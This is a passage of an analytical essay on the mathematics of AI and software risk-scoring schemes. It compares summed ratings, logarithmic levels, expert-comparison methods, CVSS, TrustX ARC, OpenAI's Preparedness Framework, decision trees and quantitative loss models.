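Dawes's method has conditions that AI risk schemes may not meet. One is that higher values on each factor must predict higher values of the outcome, whatever the values of the other factors. Harm, autonomy and weakness of governance probably meet this condition, since more of any of them rarely makes a system safer.

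Users must also standardise each factor by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Dawes calls it "nonsensical" to add exam scores and grades without standardising them. The AI schemes that add ratings use the raw numerals, so a factor on which nearly every system gets the same rating hardly affects the ranking. An office could fix this by calculating the averages and standard deviations from a file of past ratings.

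Standardising equalises the spread of the factors but not the steps between levels, which can also matter here. In a study by Robert Libby, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and 77% of them did better than formulas that imitated their own judgements. Lewis Goldberg reanalysed the data after transforming the financial ratios, whose distributions were very lopsided, and found that 72% of the formulas did better than the officers.

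The best predictor in that study was a single ratio, assets to liabilities, rather than a sum. It classified 48 of the 60 firms correctly, while the officers averaged 44.4. Something similar could happen with AI risk. The table compares two simple scores with one that weights harm, autonomy and governance 5:2:1, which are roughly the weights implied by the office's invented loss estimates. The comparison assumes that all three ratings vary equally.

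| | Correlation if the factors are unrelated | Correlation if harmful systems get closer supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Harm rating alone | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The last column assumes a correlation of −0.5 between harm and each of the other two factors, and of 0.5 between those other two. Dawes notes that different weightings seem to agree as long as the factors aren't negatively correlated. Sensible management creates a negative correlation by putting the tightest controls on the most dangerous systems. Equal weights are robust in student admissions partly because good students tend to be good at several things.

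Dawes's most practical example also depended less on the sum than it seems. The Denver police and their critics could not agree on a new bullet, so two researchers had ballistics experts rate the options on stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders, and weighted the three equally. The city council accepted the resulting choice. But all except eight of the bullets were dominated by another, so any set of weights would have led to one of those eight.

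### An outcome to check against

Dawes also recommends equal weights when nobody can measure the outcome, such as a student's eventual fulfilment as a psychologist. This would cover most AI risk scores today, but all the evidence that equal weights work comes from cases where someone did measure an outcome. Dawes replies to this kind of objection that critics should produce a case where judgement does better. That is a fair reply to critics who prefer judgement. But an office can also choose between the sum, the harm rating alone and the highest rating, and the studies of students and patients don't show which of these is best for AI.

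Incident reports can supply outcomes for testing a risk score, but the test also requires data on systems that ran without trouble and how heavily people used each system, as well as ratings made before anything went wrong. An assessor who already knows about a failure may well rate the system as riskier. Reporting is also uneven, because a chatbot that insults a customer in public is easier to notice than a benefits tool that underpays people.

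Using the score also changes the outcome. Dawes describes a waiter who expects certain guests to tip badly, neglects them and gets a poor tip. With risk scores, the effect can run the other way. If a high score leads to strict controls that prevent incidents, the score will look like a bad predictor even though it helped prevent them. An office also never sees what the systems it rejected would have done.

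The schemes' designers describe checks that fall short of this. OWASP's survey collected opinions rather than data on incidents, and its planned calibration covers only one part of the formula. Controlled attacks could provide an earlier test. Researchers could rate a hundred agents on OWASP's ten factors, run the same attacks on all of them, and see whether agents with higher sums do more damage. Such a study looks feasible because RiskRubric's testers already count successful attacks, but it would miss harm that happens without an attacker.

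A test of the summed score should compare rankings, or use the logarithms of the losses. Dawes uses correlations because they reflect rankings well, which is reasonable for grades, but AI losses could differ by factors of millions. If every step on the office's three scales multiplied the loss by ten and all rating profiles were equally common, the sum would rank all systems perfectly, but its correlation with the losses would be only 0.28 because a few huge losses would dominate.

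Suppose an organisation scores 500 systems, applies the same controls to all of them for a trial period, and records ten serious incidents. If the score were worthless, about two of the ten would occur in the 100 highest-scoring systems, and six or more would occur there less than 1% of the time. Six would be good evidence that the score contains information. The score would beat unaided judgement if experts picked 100 systems from the same files without seeing it, and clearly fewer of the incidents occurred in their picks. With only ten incidents, a difference between six and five could easily be chance, so several organisations would probably have to pool their records. They would also need to rank the systems by harm alone, to check whether adding the other ratings catches more incidents.

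## How numbers can be made fit for adding

Checking a score against incidents requires years of records. Designers can also choose numbers whose sum has a defined meaning from the start. They can define levels so that each step multiplies a measurable quantity by a fixed factor, or derive the numbers from experts' comparisons of whole systems.

### Levels that multiply

Suppose an office defines three levels of annual likelihood (0.1 to 1%, 1 to 10% and 10 to 100%) and three levels of loss (£1,000 to £10,000, £10,000 to £100,000 and £100,000 to £1 million). Moving up one level on either scale makes the expected loss roughly ten times as large. If the office numbers both scales 1 to 3, a hazard rated 3 for likelihood and 1 for loss has the same total score, 4, as one rated 1 for likelihood and 3 for loss, and the two are about equally risky. Adding works here because the ratings are rounded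 logarithms of the likelihoods and losses.

With such levels, multiplying the numerals is a mistake. In an example from Krisper, a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every half-year. The size levels go up by factors of ten, and the frequency levels run from yearly to daily. The car gets 2 for size and 3 for frequency, and the plane gets 4 and 1. Multiplying gives the car 6 and the plane 4, although the car leaks 26 litres a year and the plane leaks 200. Adding gives both a 5, which is still wrong but a smaller error. The tie arises partly because the top size level has no upper limit, so 100 litres counts the same as 11.

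### The car-safety standard

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, uses this kind of sum. For each dangerous situation that a fault could cause, engineers rate the severity of the injuries from 1 to 3, the exposure (how often drivers are in that situation) from 1 to 4, and the controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means that drivers can hardly prevent the harm. The sum of the three ratings determines how strict the development requirements are. Krisper describes all three scales as logarithmic.

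| Sum | Result | Number of the 36 profiles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | QM (ordinary quality management is enough) | 18 |
| 7 | Integrity level A | 8 |
| 8 | Integrity level B | 6 |
| 9 | Integrity level C | 3 |
| 10 | Integrity level D | 1 |

A fault scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 if it could kill people in a situation that occurs on almost every drive and that drivers can hardly control. If drivers could easily control the situation, the sum would be 8. Low ratings offset high ones, as in any sum, but that is appropriate if the risk is a product of the three factors. For example, a deadly fault matters less if it is dangerous only in a situation that most drivers meet less than once a year.

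The steps are not equal in practice. In the standard's examples, exposure level 2 covers situations that occur a few times a year, level 3 those that occur once a month or more, and level 4 those that occur on almost every drive. If level 2 starts at once a year and "almost every drive" means about 600 times a year, the lower limits are 1, 12 and 600 times a year, so the first step multiplies the frequency by 12 and the second by 50. Krisper also points out that engineers may rate exposure by either how often a situation occurs or what share of driving time it takes up, and that switching between the two can change the rating completely. These choices matter because, by Krisper's account, a drop from D to C halves the development effort.

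Engineers can count how often a situation occurs, but they have to make a value judgement about severity to say that a death is ten times as bad as a severe injury.

### How far apart two sums must be

Each level covers a range, so a higher sum does not always mean a higher risk. On the office's scales, a hazard with a likelihood of 9% and a loss of £90,000 is rated (2, 2), which sums to 4, and its expected loss is £8,100. A hazard with a likelihood of 11% and a loss of £11,000 is rated (3, 2), which sums to 5, but its expected loss is £1,210, less than a sixth as much.

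The order is certain only when the sums are at least 2 apart. A hazard with a sum of 4 has an expected loss below £10,000, whichever levels make up the sum, and one with a sum of 6 has an expected loss of at least £10,000. Two levels that each span a factor of ten give products that span a factor of 100, so the ranges for two sums stop overlapping once the sums are 2 apart. With three such scales, the sums must be at least 3 apart. If the car-safety levels were all exactly a factor of ten wide, level D would certainly be riskier than level A, but not always riskier than B or C.

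Errors of this kind may be uncommon. If hazards are spread evenly within each level on a logarithmic axis, two hazards whose sums differ by 1 are in the wrong order in one case out of 24 with two scales, and in about 8% of cases with three. These rates would be higher if hazards clustered near the boundaries between levels.

### When one scale takes bigger steps

Suppose an office uses likelihood levels that go up by factors of five, as in the UK's National Risk Register, and loss levels that go up by factors of ten. A hazard rated 5 for likelihood and 1 for loss has a sum of 6, and one rated 1 for likelihood and 4 for loss has a sum of 5. The second is riskier despite its lower sum, because it is 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as risky as a hazard rated 1 for both, while the first is 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times as risky.

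The office can correct this with weights. The logarithm of 5 is 0.699 and the logarithm of 10 is 1, so a likelihood step should count about 0.7 times as much as a loss step. The four likelihood steps then count for 2.8 and the three loss steps for 3, which restores the right order.

No single weight works if one of the scales has evenly spaced levels, because the percentage increase differs from step to step. On a scale whose levels cover 0 to 20, 20 to 40 and so on up to 100, moving from the first level to the second triples the midpoint, from 10 to 30, while moving from the fourth to the fifth raises it by 29%, from 70 to 90.

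This approach needs quantities that someone can at least estimate. People can estimate that one loss is ten times as large as another, but nobody has a unit for autonomy, so nobody can say that an unsupervised agent is ten times as autonomous as one whose actions a human approves.

### Measuring by trade-offs

In *additive conjoint measurement*, people compare whole profiles and say which is riskier. If their ranking meets certain conditions, the levels of each factor can be given values that, when added across factors, reproduce the ranking. The method doesn't need a unit for each factor in advance. The economist Gérard Debreu published a version of the theory in 1960, and the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published another in 1964.

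The theory derives equal steps from trade-offs. An assessor picks a fixed change in governance and finds the rise in harm that exactly offsets it. Starting from the new harm level, the assessor then finds the next rise that offsets the same change in governance. The two rises in harm are equal because each offsets the same change. Stevens required this kind of procedure for an interval scale.

The ranking must be complete and free of circles, so that if A is riskier than B and B is riskier than C, A is also riskier than C. Every factor must also make a difference somewhere. The other conditions are:

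- *Independence*: the order of two profiles doesn't depend on the levels they share, as weighted sums also require.
- *Double cancellation*: trade-offs add up. Suppose a rise in autonomy from 2 to 3 at least makes up for a fall in harm from 2 to 1, and a rise in autonomy from 3 to 5 at least makes up for a fall in harm from 3 to 2. Then a rise in autonomy from 2 to 5 must at least make up for a fall in harm from 3 to 1.
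- *Solvability*: if one level of a factor makes a system riskier than some other system and another level makes it less risky, a level in between makes the two equally risky.
- *The Archimedean condition*: no difference is infinitely large compared with another, so enough small steps outweigh any big one. Someone who thinks that no amount of inconvenience could ever outweigh a death rejects this.

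Double cancellation needs a separate check when there are only two factors. With three or more, it follows from the other conditions if independence holds for every group of factors.

The resulting values are unique except for their unit and starting points. The office can multiply them all by the same positive number and add a different constant for each factor, but any other change would alter the trade-offs. Each factor is therefore on an interval scale with the same unit, so the office can compare a step of harm with a step of autonomy. But equal differences in the totals need not represent equal amounts of money. If experts rank systems by expected loss, the values behave like logarithms, and each extra point multiplies the loss by the same number.

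### Ranking the four systems

Suppose experts rank the office's systems from worst to mildest as A (the plant software), B (the claims agent), D (the playlist agent) and C (the tool that drafts benefit decisions). Adding the original numerals gives the order D, B, A, C. With autonomy and governance still scored 1 to 5 and harm level 1 worth 0, the totals match the experts' ranking if and only if harm level 3 is worth more than 3 and less than 6, and level 5 is worth over 3 points more than level 3. The table uses two of the many sets of values that meet these conditions and adds an invented system E, an agent that decides benefit claims with nobody watching and no controls.

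| System | Profile | Harm levels 1, 3, 5 worth 0, 4, 8 | Harm levels 1, 3, 5 worth 0, 5, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 2, 2) | 12 | 24 |
| B | (3, 3, 4) | 11 | 12 |
| D | (1, 5, 5) | 10 | 10 |
| C | (3, 2, 2) | 8 | 9 |
| E | (3, 5, 5) | 14 | 15 |

Both sets reproduce the experts' ranking of the original four, but they differ on whether A or E is riskier. The office therefore can't use either set to rank that pair and has to ask the experts.

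If the experts answer that A is riskier than E, the office learns that raising harm from 3 to 5 adds more risk than raising it from 1 to 3. By ranking D above C, the experts judged that loosening autonomy and governance from 2 to 5 adds more risk than raising harm from 1 to 3. By ranking A above E, they judge that the same loosening adds less risk than raising harm from 3 to 5. This conclusion holds whatever numerals autonomy and governance get, and the experts only had to compare whole systems, without assigning any numbers. The answer also places A above all 75 profiles with harm at 3 or lower, because E has the highest ratings that such a profile can have.

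### A judgement that no sum can fit

Suppose the experts say that the plant software would be riskier if it acted without supervision, so (5, 5, 2) is worse than (5, 2, 2), but that supervision makes no difference to a playlist agent, so (1, 5, 2) and (1, 2, 2) are equally risky. No choice of values or weights lets a sum match both judgements, because the first requires autonomy level 5 to add more to the score than level 2, and the second requires both levels to add the same amount.

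A sum may still fit if autonomy matters less when harm is low. Suppose removing supervision triples the expected loss of every system. The increase in pounds is far larger for the plant software than for the playlist agent, but a sum of logarithms still gives the right ranking. The conflict arises only when the effect of autonomy disappears or changes direction.

An office that gets such an answer should first check what the experts mean. They may have called the playlist agents equal because the difference was too small to matter, in which case a sum could be close enough. If they mean there is no difference at all, the office needs either a formula in which harm limits the effect of autonomy or a table that scores each whole profile.

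### UTA and MACBETH

Written scales rarely satisfy solvability, because they have no level between 3 and 4 that could balance a trade-off exactly. Without solvability, independence and double cancellation do not guarantee that values exist. The logician Dana Scott gave the complete condition for finite sets in 1964, which is that the inequalities implied by the judgements must not contradict one another when added together. A computer can check this by either finding values that satisfy every inequality or showing that none exist.

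UTA, a method Eric Jacquet-Lagrèze and Yannis Siskos published in 1982, chooses a value for each rating level using linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best numbers under linear constraints. Experts first rank a few cases they know well. The program then finds level values that never fall as the rating rises and whose sums put the cases in the experts' order. If no values fit perfectly, it finds those with the smallest total error, and the errors show which cases are hard to fit. For the office's systems, the sums would have to satisfy A > E > B > D > C.

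Many solutions usually fit, so UTA also examines how far the values can vary. A later variant by Salvatore Greco, Vincent Mousseau and Roman Słowiński keeps every set of values that fits and separates the pairs whose order is always the same from those whose order depends on the set. An office could send the second kind back to its experts instead of ordering them by arbitrarily chosen numbers.

In MACBETH, which Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick developed in the 1990s, experts compare two levels at a time and rate the difference as none, very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme. The software looks for values that make every difference with a stronger label larger than every difference with a weaker one. It flags contradictions, as when someone calls the step from harm 1 to harm 2 strong but the whole step from 1 to 3 weak. The experts then review the proposed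 scale and can adjust it within the range their answers allow. They set the weights by making the same kind of judgment about full swings from the bottom of each scale to the top.

Judging differences is harder for people than ranking, but it narrows down the values faster. With either method, the values represent the experts' opinions about risk, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the experts are right.

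### The formula in CVSS version 3

CVSS, the measure of software flaws that OWASP uses as its starting point, has used both a formula and expert comparisons. The formula for the version 3 base score turns eight ratings into numbers. The rating for how attackers can reach a flaw becomes 0.85 if they can reach it over the internet, 0.62 if they can reach it only from a neighbouring network, 0.55 if they need access to the machine's own software, and 0.2 if they need physical contact. Under some conditions the formula raises a term to the 15th power.

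Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, explain where the equation came from. In 2014 and 2015, the group that maintains CVSS labelled a set of real flaws with five severity levels, from Low to Critical. It then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would score each flaw within the band for its level. They couldn't find one that always did, so the group accepted scores up to 0.5 points outside the band.

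Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute objected that the formula treats ordered categories as quantities and that nobody had justified the numbers. They compared its arithmetic to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6". They also complained that too many organisations treat the base score as the risk a flaw poses to them, according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*.

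Jonathan Spring, one of these critics, then helped to test the formula. Mell and colleagues agree that such arithmetic is usually invalid, but they consider it acceptable if people use the scores only for ranking and the ranking matches expert opinion. Twelve members of the group that maintains the formula compared 66 profiles, which cover 90% of the flaws in the US national database. A program showed them two profiles at a time, and they rated the severity of one against the other on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much greater". The program then combined the twelve rankings by vote.

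The formula's scores differed by an average of 0.13 points, and by at most 0.40, from a set of scores that fully agreed with the combined ranking. The formula put only one of the 66 profiles in the wrong band, scoring it 6.8 when it should have been High.

The test was lenient, though. Many sets of scores agree with any one ranking, and the researchers looked for the set closest to the formula. The experts maintain CVSS, so they may have remembered its scores despite instructions to ignore them. The researchers also did not check the formula on the other 2,430 profiles with a score above zero. The study supports using version 3 only to rank common flaws roughly as its maintainers would.

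The experts also disagreed with one another. On average, two experts gave different answers for 22.5% of pairs and opposite answers for 14.4%. One had rated everything backwards, which the researchers noticed and corrected. Another finished in 43 minutes, compared with an average of three and a half hours, and offered to start again. The second attempt took 48 minutes and differed from the first on 27.9% of pairs. In an earlier experiment, reported in Mell's *The Generation of Security Scoring Systems Leveraging Human Expert Opinion* (2021), experts who repeated the exercise contradicted themselves less, on 10.6% of relationships.

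### Version 4.0 and whole profiles

FIRST, the nonprofit that owns CVSS, dropped the formula in version 4.0, released on 1 November 2023 according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains how experts' comparisons of whole profiles replaced it.

There are 15,116,544 possible profiles, counting only the values that affect the score. That is far too many to compare, so FIRST sorted them into 270 groups of similar severity. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification bundles the ratings into six sets with two or three levels each. Two of the sets depend on each other and together have five possible combinations, while the other four have 3, 2, 3 and 3 levels, which gives 5 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 270.

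Experts then judged which of two groups was more severe, and FIRST used their answers to rank the groups with Elo, the chess rating system. A group gains points when experts call it more severe than another, as a player does by winning. The difference in points predicts how often an expert would call the higher-rated group more severe. With the usual chess settings, that would be 64% of the time for a lead of 100 points.

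To keep the familiar bands, FIRST asked the maintaining group's more than 30 members to mark where Low, Medium, High and Critical should begin in the ranking. Five replied, and FIRST averaged their choices. It then spread the ranked groups in each band over that band's available scores (11 for Critical, 39 for Low), so that groups with similar Elo points share a score.

Each group's score comes from a lookup table instead of a sum of ratings, so the scores can reflect interactions that no sum could represent. For example, the most severe level of one set requires that an attack work over the internet, need no special privileges and need no action by a user. Adding a need for user action lowers the level of a flaw that meets all three conditions, but adding a need for passive user action doesn't lower the level of a flaw that already needs privileges. Supervision follows the same pattern,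 since it matters for the plant software but not for the playlist agent.

The calculator still does some arithmetic with ordinal levels. The table gives each group the score of its most severe profile. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) notes that this score is too high for the less severe profiles, so the calculator subtracts a correction. To compute it, the calculator counts how many levels a profile lies below the top of its group, treating every level as an equal step. Suppose a group scores 8.0 and the next group down scores 7.0 in each of five directions. A profile that is halfway down in one direction and at the top in the other four loses 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.1 points and scores 7.9. FIRST intends such corrections to be no larger than the uncertainty in the ranking, so assuming equal steps does much less harm than in the old formula.

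### Objections to the new method

Elo points measure how reliably experts agree on which flaw is more severe, not how much more severe it is. Everyone would call a loss of £100 worse than a loss of £99, so the £100 loss would get many more points even though the difference is only £1. Spreading each band over a fixed number of scores distorts the distances again. Version 4.0 therefore has a better basis for its ranking than version 3, but differences between its scores still have no clear meaning.

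The band boundaries are weaker than the ranking because they depend on five people. Averaging their choices also treats the steps between places in a ranking as equal. If four members put a boundary near place 20 and the fifth puts it at place 60, the average is about 28, which none of them chose, while the median would be near 20.

CERT/CC, a security centre at the Software Engineering Institute, implements version 4.0 without any numerical scores. It uses tables to map the ratings to a group, and the group to a label such as High.

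FIRST warns that the base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. The comparisons also record what experts believe about severity, so they can't show whether attackers do more damage with higher-ranked flaws.

Better scoring doesn't make assessors agree on the ratings, either. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) finds systematic differences between the CVSS scores that different organisations give. One cause is that a single flaw can allow several attacks. In one case, an attacker could either exploit a difficult timing error or take an easier route that only made the system unavailable. The organisation that registered the flaw scored the attack with the greatest impact, but others may mix details of both attacks. One organisation blamed ambiguities in the specification. CVSS version 4.0 addresses some of these, for example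 by splitting the rating for an attack's complexity into two.

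## Rules that need only order, and estimates that replace the score

An office with neither measurable levels nor expert comparisons to justify its numerals can still combine its ratings if the rule uses only their order. It can also stop rating and estimate the losses directly, which takes much more work.

### What order alone allows

A rule needs only the order of the ratings if order-preserving recoding never changes how it ranks two profiles. *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) surveys the rules that pass this test, building on proofs by Orlov, Kim, Ovchinnikov and others.

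When each scale can be renumbered independently, the combined value can depend on only one of the ratings. Suppose one system has more potential for harm, another has more autonomy, and the rule ranks the first higher. Recoding can turn the two levels on each scale into any other two in the same order. The rule must therefore favour the more harmful system in every such conflict, even if it leads by one level on harm and trails by four on autonomy. Autonomy could at most break ties in harm, and if ratings can take any value in a continuous range, no single number can represent even a ranking with such tie-breaks. Marichal and Mesiar call a rule that copies one rating "dictatorial".

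An office that only wants a ranking can still rank the systems by harm, breaking ties by autonomy and then by weakness of governance. This gives the order A (the plant software), B (the claims agent), C (the benefit drafts) and D (the playlist agent). No recoding changes this order, but putting autonomy first would move D to the top.

More rules are possible if all the scales share one numbering. If raising a rating also never lowers the result, the rule must consist of maximums and minimums, such as "the lowest of the three ratings" or "the higher of autonomy and governance". An average doesn't work because it can fall between the ratings. For example, the average of (5, 2, 2) is 3, but a recoding could change 3 to 4 and leave 2 and 5 alone, so the result would depend on a numeral that none of the ratings used.

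For three scales there are 18 such rules, but only three treat the scales alike: the highest rating, the lowest and the median. Without the condition that raising a rating never lowers the result, other rules would qualify too, such as the mode (the most common rating, with ties going to the lowest). The mode turns (2, 4, 4) into 4 but (2, 4, 5) into 2, so a system can look safer after one of its ratings gets worse.

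| System | Profile | Highest rating | Median | Lower of harm and the higher of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (plant software) | (5, 2, 2) | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| B (claims agent) | (3, 3, 4) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| C (benefit drafts) | (3, 2, 2) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| D (playlist agent) | (1, 5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Applying the same renumbering to every rating doesn't change the order of the systems in any column, but the order differs between columns. The median ranks the playlist agent first, and the rule in the last column ranks it last. The median also ties the plant software with the benefit drafts because it ignores a single extreme rating, which is often the one that matters for risk. The last column's rule fits the idea that a disaster takes both a dangerous system and a lack of restraint. But under it, close supervision cancels most of the difference between a system that could kill and one that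 could not.

### What a shared scale demands

Taking the highest of several ratings makes sense only if a 5 means the same on every scale. To use this rule, the office would have to claim that an agent nobody watches is as worrying as one that could kill someone.

The office could give the levels a common meaning by defining each one as the response it would justify on its own. A 5 for harm could mean "this alone is a reason to send the system to the committee". That works for harm, but nobody can say whether a complete lack of supervision is a reason for review without knowing what the agent can do. The office could instead ask how worrying the agent's autonomy and weak governance are, given the harm it could cause. The playlist agent would then get a 1 on all three scales, and using the highest rating would no longer rank it equal to the plant software.

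### TrustX ARC as a maximum rule

In TrustX ARC, the scheme that Liu and colleagues designed at the Responsible AI Institute, the average of the twelve ratings never affects the tier. An average of at least 1.5 is supposed to lift an agent out of Low, but an average that high requires at least one rating above 1, and any such rating already lifts the agent out of Low. The highest rating therefore determines the tier, which is Low for a 1, Medium for a 2 and High for a 3.

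The one exception involves a separate five-level autonomy scale, on which assessors also place the agent. The top level, at which the user can only watch, makes the agent High whatever its ratings. Levels 3 and 4 raise a case that is "borderline" between Low and Medium, but it is unclear what such a case would be, since an agent with twelve 1s is as far from Medium as possible and a single 2 makes it Medium.

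The seven sample agents follow the maximum rule exactly:

| Sample agent | Ratings of 3 | Ratings of 2 | Average | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 4 | 8 | 2.33 | High |
| Tool-using agent | 2 | 9 | 2.08 | High |
| Physical agent, such as a self-driving car | 4 | 3 | 1.92 | High |
| Decision support | 1 | 3 | 1.42 | High |
| Transaction agent | 0 | 3 | 1.25 | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | 0 | 2 | 1.17 | Medium |
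| Code autocomplete | 0 | 2 | 1.17 | Medium |

The autonomy override changes none of these tiers, because both agents at the top autonomy level also have ratings of 3.

The scheme gives two different tiers for a code autocomplete tool. Its extension for coding assistants describes four ways of deploying them and the tier to expect for each, and a tool that only suggests code should be Low. When Liu and colleagues rate one, it comes out as Medium because it remembers the current session and may see confidential source code. Either property is enough under the maximum rule. Of the 531,441 possible profiles, only one is Low, 4,095 are Medium and the other 99.2% are High. Real agents are not spread evenly over the profiles, but none of the seven examples is Low.

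The rule also relies on a shared scale that nobody has justified. Long-term memory and irreversible actions both count as a 3, so an agent that remembers someone's taste in music for years is in the same tier as one that makes irreversible payments.

Within the High tier, the rule ignores everything except the highest rating. The decision-support system, which has one 3, faces the same class of controls as an agent with twelve 3s would, including outside validation, continuous monitoring and perhaps board approval. If a company fixes three of the physical agent's four worst properties, the agent stays in the High tier. The rule is also much more sensitive to a single mistaken 3 than a sum would be. If an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each factor, independently, a harmless agent has a 46% chance of ending up in the High tier.

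Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their scheme is too strict, citing voice technology in the UK's National Health Service, which was useful despite its high-risk features. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that stricter governance leads to better innovation in the long run. They give no evidence for the claim about innovation. The point about offsetting is more convincing, because a High tier brings more scrutiny rather than a ban, and too much scrutiny usually does less harm than too little.

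The office could reduce the number of ties by comparing the highest ratings first, then the second highest, and so on. This still uses only order and a shared numbering. It ranks the autonomous agent first among the sample agents, followed by the physical, tool-using and decision-support agents. It ranks the office's own systems D, A, B, C. The theorems on maximums and minimums do not exclude this rule, because it produces a ranking and not a value on the rating scale. But the rule is extreme, since one 3 outweighs any number of 2s. The averages rank the tool-using agent above the physical one, and the two would swap places if the top level counted as 5 instead of 3.

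### OpenAI's scorecard

OpenAI used a maximum rule in the first version of its policy for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023. It rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The model's overall level was the highest of the four ratings. GPT-4o was Medium overall in 2024 because it was narrowly Medium for persuasion and Low in the other three areas.

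OpenAI tied each level to the same decisions in every area. It would release a model only if safeguards brought it down to Medium or below, and would develop it further only at High or below. Because a High in any area was enough to stop a release, the scales had a common meaning that the office's scales lack. OpenAI itself judged whether a High for persuasion was as dangerous as a High for biological weapons.

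A revision in April 2025 dropped the overall level, removed persuasion from the tracked areas and kept only the High and Critical levels. A model that reaches High in one area now needs safeguards against that danger before release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares these levels with those of other companies. In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if, for instance, it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 that rating in April 2026 and started a restricted-access programme.

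With separate levels, OpenAI doesn't have to compare hacking with biology, and the levels indicate which safeguards a model needs. When OpenAI is unsure, it picks the higher level. It treated GPT-5 as High for biological and chemical threats without "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. The Canadian questionnaire instead gives unknown answers the lowest score.

### Decision trees

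Some researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, where critics had attacked the CVSS formula, proposed replacing the score with a decision tree. They published Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) in 2019. The US cybersecurity agency CISA uses a version with four questions about a software flaw:

- Is anyone exploiting it? (no, a working example exists, or yes)
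- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Does it give them partial or total control?
- How badly would it affect the organisation's mission and the public? (low, medium or high)

The answers make 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 paths, each ending in one of four instructions. These range from "Track", which means patching on the usual schedule, to "Act", which means fixing the flaw as soon as possible and involving senior leaders. The tree contains no numbers. The method is "stakeholder-specific" because a company that writes patches faces different decisions from one that installs them, so each gets its own tree.

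The tree's result can depend on all four questions, despite their unrelated scales, because the tree refers to levels by their descriptions. Renumbering "total control" as 7 changes nothing, since the instruction is attached to the words. The theorems that seem to forbid such a result cover formulas that have to work for any ordered scale, whatever its levels mean. Marichal and Mesiar show how much this requirement excludes. For two ratings on a shared scale, only four formulas meet it (the first rating, the second, the higher or the lower), but with five levels there are 5²⁵, or about 300 quadrillion, ways to fill in a table. Most of those tables would be absurd, so someone who knows what the levels mean has to choose one.

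The office could use this tree:

- If harm is 1, record the system and stop.
- If harm is 4 or 5, send it to the committee.
- If harm is 2 or 3, send it to the committee only if autonomy and weakness of governance are both at least 3. Otherwise, a manager reviews it.

The plant software and the claims agent go to the committee, a manager reviews the benefit drafts, and the office only records the playlist agent. The tree uses supervision only when harm is 2 or 3, whereas in a weighted sum a given supervision rating would add the same points at every level of harm. Of the 125 possible profiles, 68 go to the committee, 32 go to a manager and 25 need only a record.

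The cut-offs are still judgements, and a system just below one gets noticeably lighter treatment. But people can debate them in plain terms, for example by asking whether the committee should review an unsupervised agent with a harm rating of 2. A tree also has to stay small, because nobody could check what happens to all 531,441 profiles that TrustX ARC's twelve factors allow. And a tree doesn't rank the cases that go to the committee.

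### Votes against a boundary

Outranking methods, which the French decision theorist Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s, compare options scale by scale and count the scales in favour. ELECTRE TRI, from the early 1990s, uses this idea to sort options into ordered categories. The user describes the boundary of a category as a profile. An option reaches the category if scales with enough total weight support placing it at or above the profile, and no scale vetoes this. The full method also uses thresholds for how much two ratings differ, so only simplified versions work with order alone.

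Suppose the office sets the boundary for High at (4, 3, 3). Harm has two votes, autonomy and governance have one each, and a system needs two of the four votes to be rated High. A harm rating of 1 vetoes a High rating. The plant software gets two votes from harm. The claims agent falls short on harm but gets one vote each from autonomy and governance, so both systems are High. The benefit drafts get no votes. The playlist agent gets two votes, but its harm rating of 1 keeps it out of High.

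Votes resemble the weights in a sum, but they only determine which combinations of scales are enough for a High rating. Here, harm is enough by itself, and so are autonomy and governance together. It doesn't matter how far a rating is above the boundary. The result depends heavily on the number of votes required. If the office required three instead of two, none of the four systems would be High.

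An office that doesn't trust any of these rules can publish the profiles and report only which systems dominate which others. With random profiles on twelve three-level scales, neither system would dominate the other in 98.5% of pairs. Among the seven sample agents of Liu and colleagues, however, one agent dominates the other in 12 of the 21 pairs, one pair is identical, and neither dominates in the remaining eight. Five of those eight involve the decision-support system, because its data is more sensitive than that of most of the others. For a buyer who cares mainly about confidential data, knowing this is more useful than any of the averages.

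### Estimating the loss

An office cannot use order-based rules to work out how much to spend on a control, or whether one dangerous system is worse than ten mediocre ones. For that it needs estimates in real units, such as attacks per year, probabilities and money.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this kind for SaferAI, a nonprofit. They explain one in full, in which criminal groups steal and encrypt the data of small and medium-sized companies and demand a ransom. These are the inputs for attacks without AI:

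| Input | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | Estimated number of groups of this kind |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | Estimate |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% | Product of nine steps, each with a chance of 50% to 90% |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.8 million | About $165,000 in ransom and $650,000 in recovery costs |

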